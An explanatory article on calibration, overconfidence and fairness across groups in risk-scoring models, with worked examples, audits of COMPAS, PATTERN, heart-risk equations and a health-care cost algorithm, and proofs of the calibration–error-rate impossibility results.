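# Miscalibration and fairness: when a model is overconfident for one group but not another

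## Calibration, overconfidence and measures of group fairness

A predictive model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. If a hospital's model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of heart disease, about 200 of them should have it. Hospitals, courts and banks use such models to help decide whom to treat, release or lend to, so systematic errors in the probabilities will distort those decisions. A model can be reliable for a population as a whole but unreliable for part of it. For example, it may be well calibrated for men but far too confident for women. Researchers in algorithmic fairness disagree about whether such a gap is unfair to the group concerned, partly because some of the measures involved sound alike but measure different things.

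A made-up example helps distinguish these concepts. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. A model predicts a 0.8 probability of some outcome (a disease, a new arrest, an unpaid loan) for half of each group and 0.2 for the other half. The actual outcomes then differ between the two groups.

| Group | Probability given | People | Have the outcome | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 |
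| A | 0.2 | 500 | 100 (20%) | 400 |
| B | 0.8 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 200 |
| B | 0.2 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 |

### Scores, base rates and calibration

A person's score, S, is the probability that the model assigns to them. Y is 1 for people who have the outcome or will have it and 0 for everyone else, and G is a person's group. The base rate of a group g is the share of its members with the outcome, P(Y = 1 | G = g). Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom have the outcome, so both base rates are 50%.

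A score is calibrated if, for every value r,

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r.

In words: among all the people with score r, a share r has the outcome. Calibration within groups is the same condition for each group separately,

P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) = r.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) explains calibration with a count. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.6, about 60 of them should have the outcome. The model is calibrated for A, where 80% of the people at 0.8 and 20% of the people at 0.2 have the outcome. For B the shares are 60% and 40%, so both scores are wrong. Even in A, though, the score describes 500 people as a group. Calibration gives no information about how any one of them will turn out, according to *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning.

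There is a weaker condition, same-score parity, which the technical literature mostly calls sufficiency. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group,

P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = b),

and leaves open whether that common share equals r. The philosopher Lily Hu gives both versions: Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, notes that the weaker one simply drops the final "= r". Suppose the outcome rates in A had also been 60% and 40%. The scores would then be wrong for everyone and same-score parity would still hold.

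When same-score parity holds, the share of people at score r who have the outcome is the same in every group, so replacing r with that share produces calibration within groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) therefore treats the two conditions as equivalent up to a relabelling. Relabelling does not work for the actual A and B, because a score of 0.8 would have to stay at 0.8 for A and become 0.6 for B. That requires knowing who belongs to which group or having some other information that separates them.

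*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the failure as the difference between the groups' outcome rates at each score. For groups A and B, the difference is 20 percentage points at a score of 0.8 and minus 20 points at 0.2.

### Overconfidence and overprediction

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own predicted answer, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the larger of S and 1 − S. A score of 0.2 is therefore a prediction of "no" with 80% confidence, and a score of 0.8 is a prediction of "yes" with the same confidence, so confidence is 80% for everyone in the example. In A, the model correctly predicts the outcome for 400 people at each score, an accuracy of 80%. In B, it does so for 300 at each score, an accuracy of 60%. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, so it is zero for A and 20 percentage points for B.

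*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies this measure to XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, in groups defined by ethnicity and education. Overconfidence ranged from 1.7 points in one group to 11.6 points among Hispanic respondents with a college education. The model's average confidence varied little between groups. In nine of them it was between 56% and 58%, while accuracy ranged from 48% to 55%. The made-up model has a cruder version of the same fault, since its confidence is the same in both groups but its accuracy is lower in one.

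Overconfidence is different from overprediction, which occurs when a group's average score is higher than its base rate. B's average score is 0.5 and its base rate is 50%, so the model does not overpredict for B. Half of B's scores are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low, so the errors cancel. Every score in B is too extreme, but B still passes any check that compares averages. B's scores also satisfy a fairness criterion that the philosopher Benjamin Eva calls base rate tracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes this criterion as requiring average scores to mirror the groups' base rates.

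The opposite can also happen. Suppose a third group, C, again has half its members scored 0.8 and half scored 0.2. In this group, 70% of the first half and 10% of the second have the outcome, so every score is 10 percentage points too high.

| Group | Average score | Base rate | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

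The model overpredicts for C but is not overconfident across the whole group. It is wrong more often than its confidence implies when it answers "yes" and less often when it answers "no".

Medical statisticians have long kept these two faults apart. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, speak of the "height" of the probabilities, meaning whether they are too high or too low on average, and of their "width", meaning whether they spread too far towards 0 and 1. Two numbers from a small regression capture them. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), one fits

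logit P(Y = 1) = α + β logit(S)

to people whose outcomes are known. The ideal values are α = 0 and β = 1. An intercept α below 0 points to overprediction, and a slope β below 1 to scores that are too extreme, which *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* describes in so many words as overconfidence. (Statisticians often estimate α with β held at 1.) B has an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of about 0.29. C, with β held at 1, has an intercept of about −0.62, and its slope, fitted freely, is about 1.1.

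Some real models have one of these faults, and others have both. The 2024 guidance uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its running example. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, but its slope was 0.93, so the spread of its scores was about right. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same first author, reports a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that had both faults. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63.

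Audits that compare only average predicted and observed risk can miss calibration errors that differ between groups. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.00 for Black patients, white patients, women and men. However, the average distance between score and observed risk was 0.015 for Black patients, against 0.008 to 0.012 in the other groups. The difference is slight, and the calibration slopes looked acceptable in every group, so this is not a case of serious overconfidence.

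### Errors at a cut-off

Users of a score often choose a cut-off and flag everyone above it. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not have the outcome, and the false negative rate is the share of people left unflagged among those who do. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two rates for group g are

P(S > 0.5 | Y = 0, G = g) and P(S ≤ 0.5 | Y = 1, G = g).

In group A, 500 people lack the outcome and 100 of them have a score of 0.8, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group B, 200 of the 500 people who lack the outcome have that score, so the rate is 40%. The false negative rates are also 20% and 40%. Error-rate balance, which many papers call equalized odds, requires each of these two rates to be equal across groups, and for this model neither is.

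The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have the trait out of all those *predicted* to have it, whereas the usual denominator is everyone who lacks the trait. The two agree in the example because in each group 500 people lack the outcome and 500 are above the cut-off, but they usually differ. At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 164 had a benign tumour. In all, 460 women had benign tumours, so the false positive rate in the usual sense is 164 out of 460, or 36%. The encyclopedia's wording gives 164 out of 578, or 28%. The choice of denominator matters here because the share of wrong flags among all flags is related to same-score parity. Both concern how often people given a certain prediction have the outcome, while error rates concern how often people who have the outcome, or lack it, are misclassified.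 In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, critics pointed to error rates and defenders pointed to same-score parity. The encyclopedia's own account of that dispute relies on the usual sense of the false positive rate.

Error rates depend on the cut-off, so Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define balance using the scores themselves. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome have the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class means the same for people with the outcome. Among people without the outcome, the average is (100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.32 in A and (200 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.44 in B. Among people with the outcome, the averages are 0.68 in A and 0.56 in B. On average, then, members of B score higher than members of A if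 they don't have the outcome and lower if they do.

B's higher error rates come from how little the score separates people in B, not from the model's overconfidence. The two halves of A differ by 60 percentage points in how often they have the outcome, while the two halves of B differ by only 20. Suppose someone corrects B's scores, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 becomes 0.4. The model is now calibrated for both groups, but with the cut-off still at 0.5, the same people in B are above it and B's false positive rate is still 40%. The theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, on the conflict between calibration and balance when base rates differ, doesn't explain the gap in error rates either, because the base rates here are equal.

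### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) sort predictions into bins by confidence, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. Group A's only point, at (0.8, 0.8), is on the diagonal, and group B's, at (0.8, 0.6), is below it.

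Medical researchers usually plot the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share with the outcome on the vertical. B has two points in this plot, (0.2, 0.4) above the diagonal and (0.8, 0.6) below it, and the line through them is flatter than the diagonal. For a yes-or-no outcome, a plot of scores is more informative than a plot of confidence. C looks perfect in a plot of confidence because its accuracies of 70% and 90% fall into one bin and average to 80%, but both its points lie below the diagonal in a plot of scores. Neither plot shows how many people each point represents, so a large gap may involve only a few cases.

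Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. All the predictions in the example have a confidence of 0.8, so there is only one bin to fill. For A the result is |0.8 − 0.8| = 0. For B it is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2. In the pooled population the model is right about 1,400 people out of 2,000, or 70%, and the ECE is 0.1. With bins for scores in place of confidence, the three results are the same.

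The pooled figure describes neither group, and its size depends on B's share of the population. If B made up 5% of the population, the pooled ECE would be 0.01, which most people would take as a sign of good calibration, but the error within B would still be 0.2. Something similar happened with the classifier of offensive comments in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026). Its overall ECE was 0.013, but it was systematically overconfident on comments that mention identity groups, and its error rate on comments mentioning white people was about four times its error rate on the background text.

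Pooled ECE can be zero even when the model is miscalibrated for both groups. For example, B could be pooled with an equally large group in which everyone scored 0.8 has the outcome and no one scored 0.2 does. The model is underconfident for that group by as much as it is overconfident for B. Across both groups, 80% of the people scored 0.8 and 20% of those scored 0.2 have the outcome, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data.

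When the ECE is computed separately for each group, it tends to be too high for small groups. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction add to the total instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated model and a sample of 50 people at 0.8 and 50 at 0.2, with one bin for each score, the ECE will average about 0.045 from chance alone. With 5,000 people at each score, it will average about 0.0045. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this effect "folding" and shows that it can be substantial for a smoothed relative of the ECE. Minority groups tend to be small in the data, so a raw gap between groups reflects sample size as well as any real miscalibration. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) had already raised this problem for fairness checks.

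Some researchers now avoid the ECE for that reason. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compare groups by the difference between base rate and average score and by the intercepts of the regression above. They note that both measures stay unbiased when group sizes differ. However, both show only whether a group's scores are too high or too low overall, so they are zero for A and B and miss B's overconfidence. A check by group also needs the slope or the diagram, and some allowance for group size.

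### Where unfairness might lie

Suppose the outcome is a new arrest and a court detains everyone with a score above 0.5. It will detain 100 people in A and 200 in B who would not have been arrested again. Is B treated unfairly, and if so, does the unfairness come from the score, the decisions based on it, or something else?

The objection to the score is that 0.8 means a risk of 80% in A but 60% in B. A judge who knows this has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, while a judge who does not know it will act on a number that is too high for the person in B. This argument does not depend on a cut-off. But the same miscalibration gives the other half of B scores that are too low, which works in their favour in court, so B as a whole is not obviously worse off.

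If the unfairness lies in the decisions, the effect of overconfidence depends largely on how the court uses the scores. At a cut-off of 0.5, correcting B's scores changes no decisions. At a cut-off of 0.7, the court detains 500 members of B under the original scores, 200 of them needlessly, and none under the corrected scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

The extra errors for group B may not be unfair, because the available data may be less predictive for people in B. Some of those errors would then remain even in a carefully built model. This defence works less well for the overconfidence, since a model with little information about people in B could still avoid overconfidence by giving them less extreme scores, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

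## What audits of risk scores in use have found

To audit a score that courts, hospitals or colleges already use, researchers find out which of the people scored went on to have the outcome, then compare the groups. Auditors have reached opposite verdicts from the same records, mostly because they compared different quantities or chose different outcomes.

### College admission tests

Psychologists had a rule for such comparisons decades before the disputes over risk software. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, examined the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American colleges use in admissions partly because it predicts students' grades. She called a test biased for members of a group if it makes consistent errors when predicting their results. Suppose a college fits one line that predicts grades from SAT scores, and the line gives an average grade of 2.6 for a score of 500. If Black students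 with that score average only 2.4, and the shortfall recurs at other scores, the test overpredicts for them. The test passes if the groups share one regression line, so that at every score s

E(Y | S = s, G = a) = E(Y | S = s, G = b),

where Y is now a student's grade. This is same-score parity with average grades in place of the share of people who have an outcome. One group may still score lower than another on average. Under Cleary's rule that is no sign of bias as long as its grades are lower to match.

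Cleary compared Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed and the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition it was slightly biased in their favour. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 institutions and looked especially for underprediction of Black students' grades. A single equation did not fit both groups at ten of the institutions, but equations suited to white students predicted grades for Black students that were about right or too high. In 2008, Krista Mattern and colleagues at the College Board, which owns the SAT, found overprediction for Black and Hispanic students and underprediction for women in data from 110 colleges.

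Overpredicting a college applicant's grades makes admission more likely, but a court risk score that is too high counts against the person.

### COMPAS: the dispute over race

The best-known audit of a court's risk score concerns COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sells to American courts and probation services. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, kept those whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some municipal offences. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Their tables cover 7,214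 defendants, and the figures for the two largest groups are as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

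ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* reanalyzed the same data and rejected the charge of racial bias. Hamilton (2019) explains in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* that the company relied on a different measure, the share of people rated medium or high risk who went on to reoffend, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica had published the same two figures, so the numbers were not in dispute. COMPAS could not have passed both sides' tests, because the base rates of reoffending differed so much between the two groups.

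Three criminologists made the fullest case for the defence. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), applied the approach from educational testing to 5,278 Black and white defendants. They fitted a regression of the form

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × score + γ × Black + δ × (score × Black) + terms for age and sex.

A nonzero γ would mean that Black defendants were arrested more or less often than white defendants with the same score, and a nonzero δ would mean that the relation between score and arrest was steeper or flatter for Black defendants. Neither coefficient was detectably different from zero. With δ left out, the odds of a new arrest were only 1.09 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants with the same score, age and sex.

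The same pattern appears without a regression. The share of white defendants with a new arrest was 29% in the low-risk category, 53% in the medium and 73% in the high, compared with 35%, 56% and 75% of Black defendants. The low category had about 1,400 defendants in each group, so its gap is too large to attribute to chance. The gap may arise because the category combines scores of 1 to 4, and white defendants' scores cluster towards the bottom of the scale. Even so, all three gaps run in the opposite direction from ProPublica's headline. If the same COMPAS label meant different risks for the two groups, the tool underpredicted new arrests for Black defendants relative to white ones.

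Other researchers looked at single scores instead of categories. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) plots the rate of reoffending at each score and concludes that COMPAS appears to satisfy same-score parity well. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found that rates were roughly equal across groups at each of the ten levels. These results don't show that COMPAS is calibrated in the strict sense, because a score of 7 is a rank, not a 70% probability of reoffending.

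Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's method. They objected that Northpointe had developed the scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, but the county did use the score before trial, so an audit of its use has to cover those defendants. They also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. When they flagged only the high scores, the false positive rate dropped to 5% for white and 14% for Black defendants. However, the ratio between the two rates rose from about two to nearly three, so the choice of cut-off does not account for the disparity.

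*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters built their two-year data. Among people with less than two years of records, they kept those with a new arrest and dropped those without one. The data therefore contain too many reoffenders, and the overall reoffending rate should be about 36%, not 45%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, since each is calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who did not. However, the published reoffending rates at each score are too high. Because the mistake applied to Black and white defendants alike, it probably affects the comparison between them less than it affects the reoffending rate at any one score.

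### COMPAS: the gap between women and men

In the Broward data, reoffending rates among people with the same score differed more by sex than by race, although the 2016 dispute was about race. ProPublica reported that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Allen Downey recalculated the figures for a data science textbook and got 51% for women and 64% for men. He estimated that women score one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

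Flores and colleagues discussed only race, but their regression also shows the gap. Among defendants of the same score, age and race, the odds of a new arrest were 39% lower for women than for men. This is strong evidence that COMPAS overpredicts for women, although the same regression showed no overprediction for Black defendants.

The gap is wider in COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) examined 4,020 defendants and found that only 16% of the women predicted to reoffend violently did so, against 34% of the men. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend violently, women were less likely than men to have been wrongly predicted to do so. The score therefore appears lenient towards women when judged by false positive rates, the measure ProPublica used for race, but appears to exaggerate their risk when judged by how often people predicted to reoffend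 violently do so.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) found that COMPAS's predictions were wrong mostly at high scores for women and Hispanic defendants, and mostly at low scores for men. This analysis treats a score of 5 as a prediction that the person will reoffend, so, unlike Downey's comparison, it depends on a cut-off.

Women reoffend less often than men, so a risk score that doesn't fully account for this difference will be too high for women. Northpointe offers a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

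### PATTERN: a federal tool with separate versions for men and women

The US federal prison system uses separate versions of its risk tool, PATTERN, for men and women. The tool adds up points for age, criminal record, conduct in prison, education and similar items. Each sex has one version that predicts any reoffending and another that predicts violent reoffending. The results affect how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those who stay in the lower-risk categories on both predictions can earn five more days.

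The law that created PATTERN requires a yearly check of its accuracy and racial neutrality. As of January 2026, the latest check listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, from August 2024. It follows 35,136 men and 5,157 women for three years after their release in the year to September 2019. Reoffending means a new arrest or a return to federal custody, and violent reoffending means an arrest for a violent act. The table gives the difference in reoffending, in percentage points, between each group and white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means PATTERN overpredicts for the group relative to white people.

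| Group | Men, any | Men, violent | Women, any | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

At their last assessment before release, Black and white women had nearly the same average PATTERN score for general reoffending (20.5 and 20.3), but 26.6% of the Black women and 34.2% of the white women reoffended over the next three years. The report does not establish why PATTERN overstated Black women's risk relative to white women's, but the groups differed on some of the items that add points. For example, 34% of the Black women had a disciplinary report from prison, compared with about 25% of the white women.

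PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending and underpredicts violent reoffending for Black men relative to white men. The harm from the overprediction is clearer than that from a gap in a laboratory model, because the general version put 59% of Black men in the higher-risk categories, compared with 38% of white men. Among men in those categories, 66% of the Black men and 72% of the white men reoffended. The false positive rates were 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. PATTERN's general version for men fails both of the two tests by race, while COMPAS passed one.

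The gap for Black men and Black women had grown since the previous year's release group, though earlier revalidations had found the same pattern. Some of the other estimates are based on few people. For example, the sample includes only 96 Asian women, one of whom had a new arrest for violence.

Even with separate versions for men and women, reoffending rates differ by sex among people with the higher-risk label. On the general tools, 68% of the men and 61% of the women with that label reoffended. That gap is about half as wide as the gap between men and women rated high risk by COMPAS, but the populations and follow-up periods differ too much for a firm comparison.

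### Cardiovascular risk equations

COMPAS and PATTERN give points, so an audit can show only that the same score means different things for different groups. The equations doctors use for heart disease give probabilities, which researchers can compare with what happened. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Black women, white women, Black men and white men each had a separate equation. Under the guidelines of the time, doctors could consider prescribing a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for patients with a risk of 7.5% or more.

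Andrew DeFilippis and colleagues tested the equations in 2015 on 4,227 people from a multi-ethnic American study. Predicted risk exceeded observed risk by 86% among men and 67% among women. In 2018, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues used a wider set of studies and found an average overestimate closer to 20%. They also found that the separate equations for Black adults gave erratic estimates. For about a third of Black adults, the estimate was either less than 70% or more than 250% of the estimate for a white adult with otherwise identical measurements. These errors could leave some Black patients untreated and lead others to be treated unnecessarily, and they would partly cancel out in an average over the whole group.

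In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced replacement equations called PREVENT. Their developers used data on more than three million people, kept separate equations for women and men, added kidney function as an input and removed race. The American guideline on high blood pressure adopted the equations in 2025.

A risk model that leaves out race can still be miscalibrated within racial groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, explains that a model that ignores group membership will give equal scores to people with unequal risks if the groups differ in risk even after it accounts for every other available factor. The audit cites earlier work which found that credit scores understate the risk of default for Black borrowers. The lender refused to share its own score, so the auditors trained a substitute on the same applicant information. Their calibration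 plots describe this substitute, which may differ from the lender's score.

### A health-care score that was calibrated for cost

In the audits so far, the auditors tested the score against roughly the outcome it was supposed to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 how much an audit's result can depend on the choice of outcome. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra care, such as additional nursing support and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score entered the programme automatically. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital.

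The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Judged by cost, it did well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar medical bills. Judged by illness, it did badly. Among patients at the 97th percentile, the Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and the white patients 3.8. In the notation used for Cleary's rule, with G for race,

E(cost | S = s, G = Black) ≈ E(cost | S = s, G = white),

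but

E(conditions | S = s, G = Black) > E(conditions | S = s, G = white).

The score could predict cost accurately and still understate how ill Black patients were, because they cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients. One reason is unequal access to care, since patients who see a doctor less often have smaller bills but may be just as ill. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, so cost was the wrong outcome to predict. If the hospital had selected patients by illness, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients would have risen from 18% to 47%. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the algorithm.

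*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) re-examines this case with a finer method. It converts the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve that can only rise with the score, and then searches for kinds of patients for whom the prediction fails. The search uses 148 facts about the previous year, such as diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs, but not race or sex. Overall, the predictions closely matched the outcomes, averaging 1.35 conditions per patient against 1.36 observed. However, they were wrong in all five groups of similar patients that the main search identified.

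In one subgroup, made up largely of people with hypertension, the score predicted too little illness for both Black and white patients. The subgroup held 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore comes from an error about this type of patient, which affects Black patients more because a larger share of them are in the subgroup. A developer could correct such an error without using race. But the hospital never used the score to count conditions, so the audit measures how well a cost score can substitute for a measure of illness.

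### Outcomes that the records miss or distort

Cost was a poor measure of illness, but the hospital's records also contained a better one. Audits of criminal justice scores usually have no second measure to compare with arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what the person does.

Differences in policing can hide miscalibration in a risk score. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40% of the people with a given score are arrested again, so the score passes the test of same-score parity. If police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the true rates of reoffending are 50% and 67%. The score then overstates the risk of the more heavily policed group relative to the other, but this can't be detected from the arrest records.

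This weakens the defence of COMPAS by Flores and colleagues, who wrote that racial differences in rates of new arrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias." If police in Broward County arrested Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, equal arrest rates at each score would hide overprediction of crime for Black defendants. The audits cannot show whether that happened. Uneven arrests of this kind would also probably mean that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending for Black people by more than rearrest data show. The possibility casts doubt on the finding that PATTERN underpredicts violence by Black men, since uneven arrests alone could produce that result.

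The National Institute of Justice writes that it is often hard or impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is genuine or reflects systemic bias. Since 2023, the Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions. That would exclude arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it would do little about offences that the police never detect, and it would add the effects of any uneven treatment by prosecutors and courts.

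Decisions based on a score also affect which outcomes an auditor can observe. A jailed defendant has little chance to reoffend, and a rejected applicant cannot default on a loan. If judges detain the most dangerous of the high-scoring defendants, those they release will reoffend less often than all high-scoring defendants would have if released, and the score will appear to overpredict. If judges detain people more readily in one group than in another, the size of this effect will differ between the groups. A similar problem occurs in medicine, where a patient who takes a statin because of a high risk estimate may avoid a heart attack they would otherwise have had.

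The revalidation of PATTERN largely avoids this difficulty, at least for PATTERN's own influence. Everyone in the sample had left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, and researchers calculated the scores from old records, so decisions based on PATTERN could not have altered the results. The next group to leave prison includes people who earned earlier release through their scores, and they went home during a pandemic that may have changed whom the police arrested.

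## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In the dispute over COMPAS, defenders wanted a score to mean the same thing in every group and critics wanted equal error rates. If the groups have different base rates, an imperfect score cannot fully meet both demands. Several theorems state which combinations of conditions are impossible, and researchers have since studied what is possible under weaker conditions.

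Two groups are enough to show the conflict. The first is group A from the made-up example, which has a base rate of 50%. The second is a new group C, which replaces the earlier group C. Like group A, it has 1,000 people, but only 200 have a score of 0.8 and the other 800 have a score of 0.2.

| Group | Score | People | Have the outcome | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
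| A | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| C | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| C | 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |

The score is calibrated within both groups, and C's base rate is 32%. With a cut-off of 0.5, both error rates are still 20% in A. In C, the false positive rate is 40 out of 680, or 5.9%, and the false negative rate is 160 out of 320, or 50%. Although every probability is correct, people who will not have the outcome are more than three times as likely to be above the cut-off in A as in C.

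### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. They prove that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof uses only averages. For a given group, let p be the base rate, x the average score of members without the outcome, and y the average score of members with it.

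1. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate. Among the people with score r, a share r has the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. The same is true of the whole group once the scores are added together. In C the total is 200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2 = 320, and 320 people have the outcome.

2. The average score is also a weighted average of x and y, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This rearranges to x + p(y − x) = p.

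3. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. For a second group with base rate q, then, x + q(y − x) = q. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p − q)(y − x) = p − q.

If p and q differ, y − x must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this requires y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

Rewriting the equation in step 2 as (1 − p)x = p(1 − y) helps show why base rates matter. The left side is the probability that the model wrongly gives to people without the outcome, and the right side is the probability that it fails to give to people with it. The two sides are equal when the score is calibrated, and in both A and C they come to 0.16. In C, the left side is spread over 680 people without the outcome, so their average score is 0.235, against 0.32 in A. The right side is spread over only 320 people with the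 outcome, so their average score falls further short, at 0.5, against 0.68 in A.

The proof applies however the scores are produced, whether by a simple checklist, a complex model or a human judge, and it includes methods that use group membership or chance. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the model knows the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of features, so better statistical estimation would not remove the conflict. More informative features can reduce it, but they remove it only if prediction becomes perfect. An approximate version of the theorem shows that a score can nearly satisfy the three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

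When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the base rate as their score. It can also still fail to meet them, as in the example of groups A and B after B's scores were corrected.

The proof uses calibration only in step 1, so it applies to any score whose average matches the base rate in each group, even a badly overconfident one. A similar argument covers scores that are miscalibrated in the same way for every group and so satisfy same-score parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) replaces each score with the share of people at that score who have the outcome. It also replaces balance with separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, same-score parity and separation can both hold only if the score perfectly distinguishes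 people with the outcome from people without it.

### Error rates at a cut-off

For decisions made at a cut-off, Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives the formula

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are a group's false positive and false negative rates, p is its base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

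The formula comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the cut-off correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person correctly flagged, (1 − PPV)/PPV people are wrongly flagged. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

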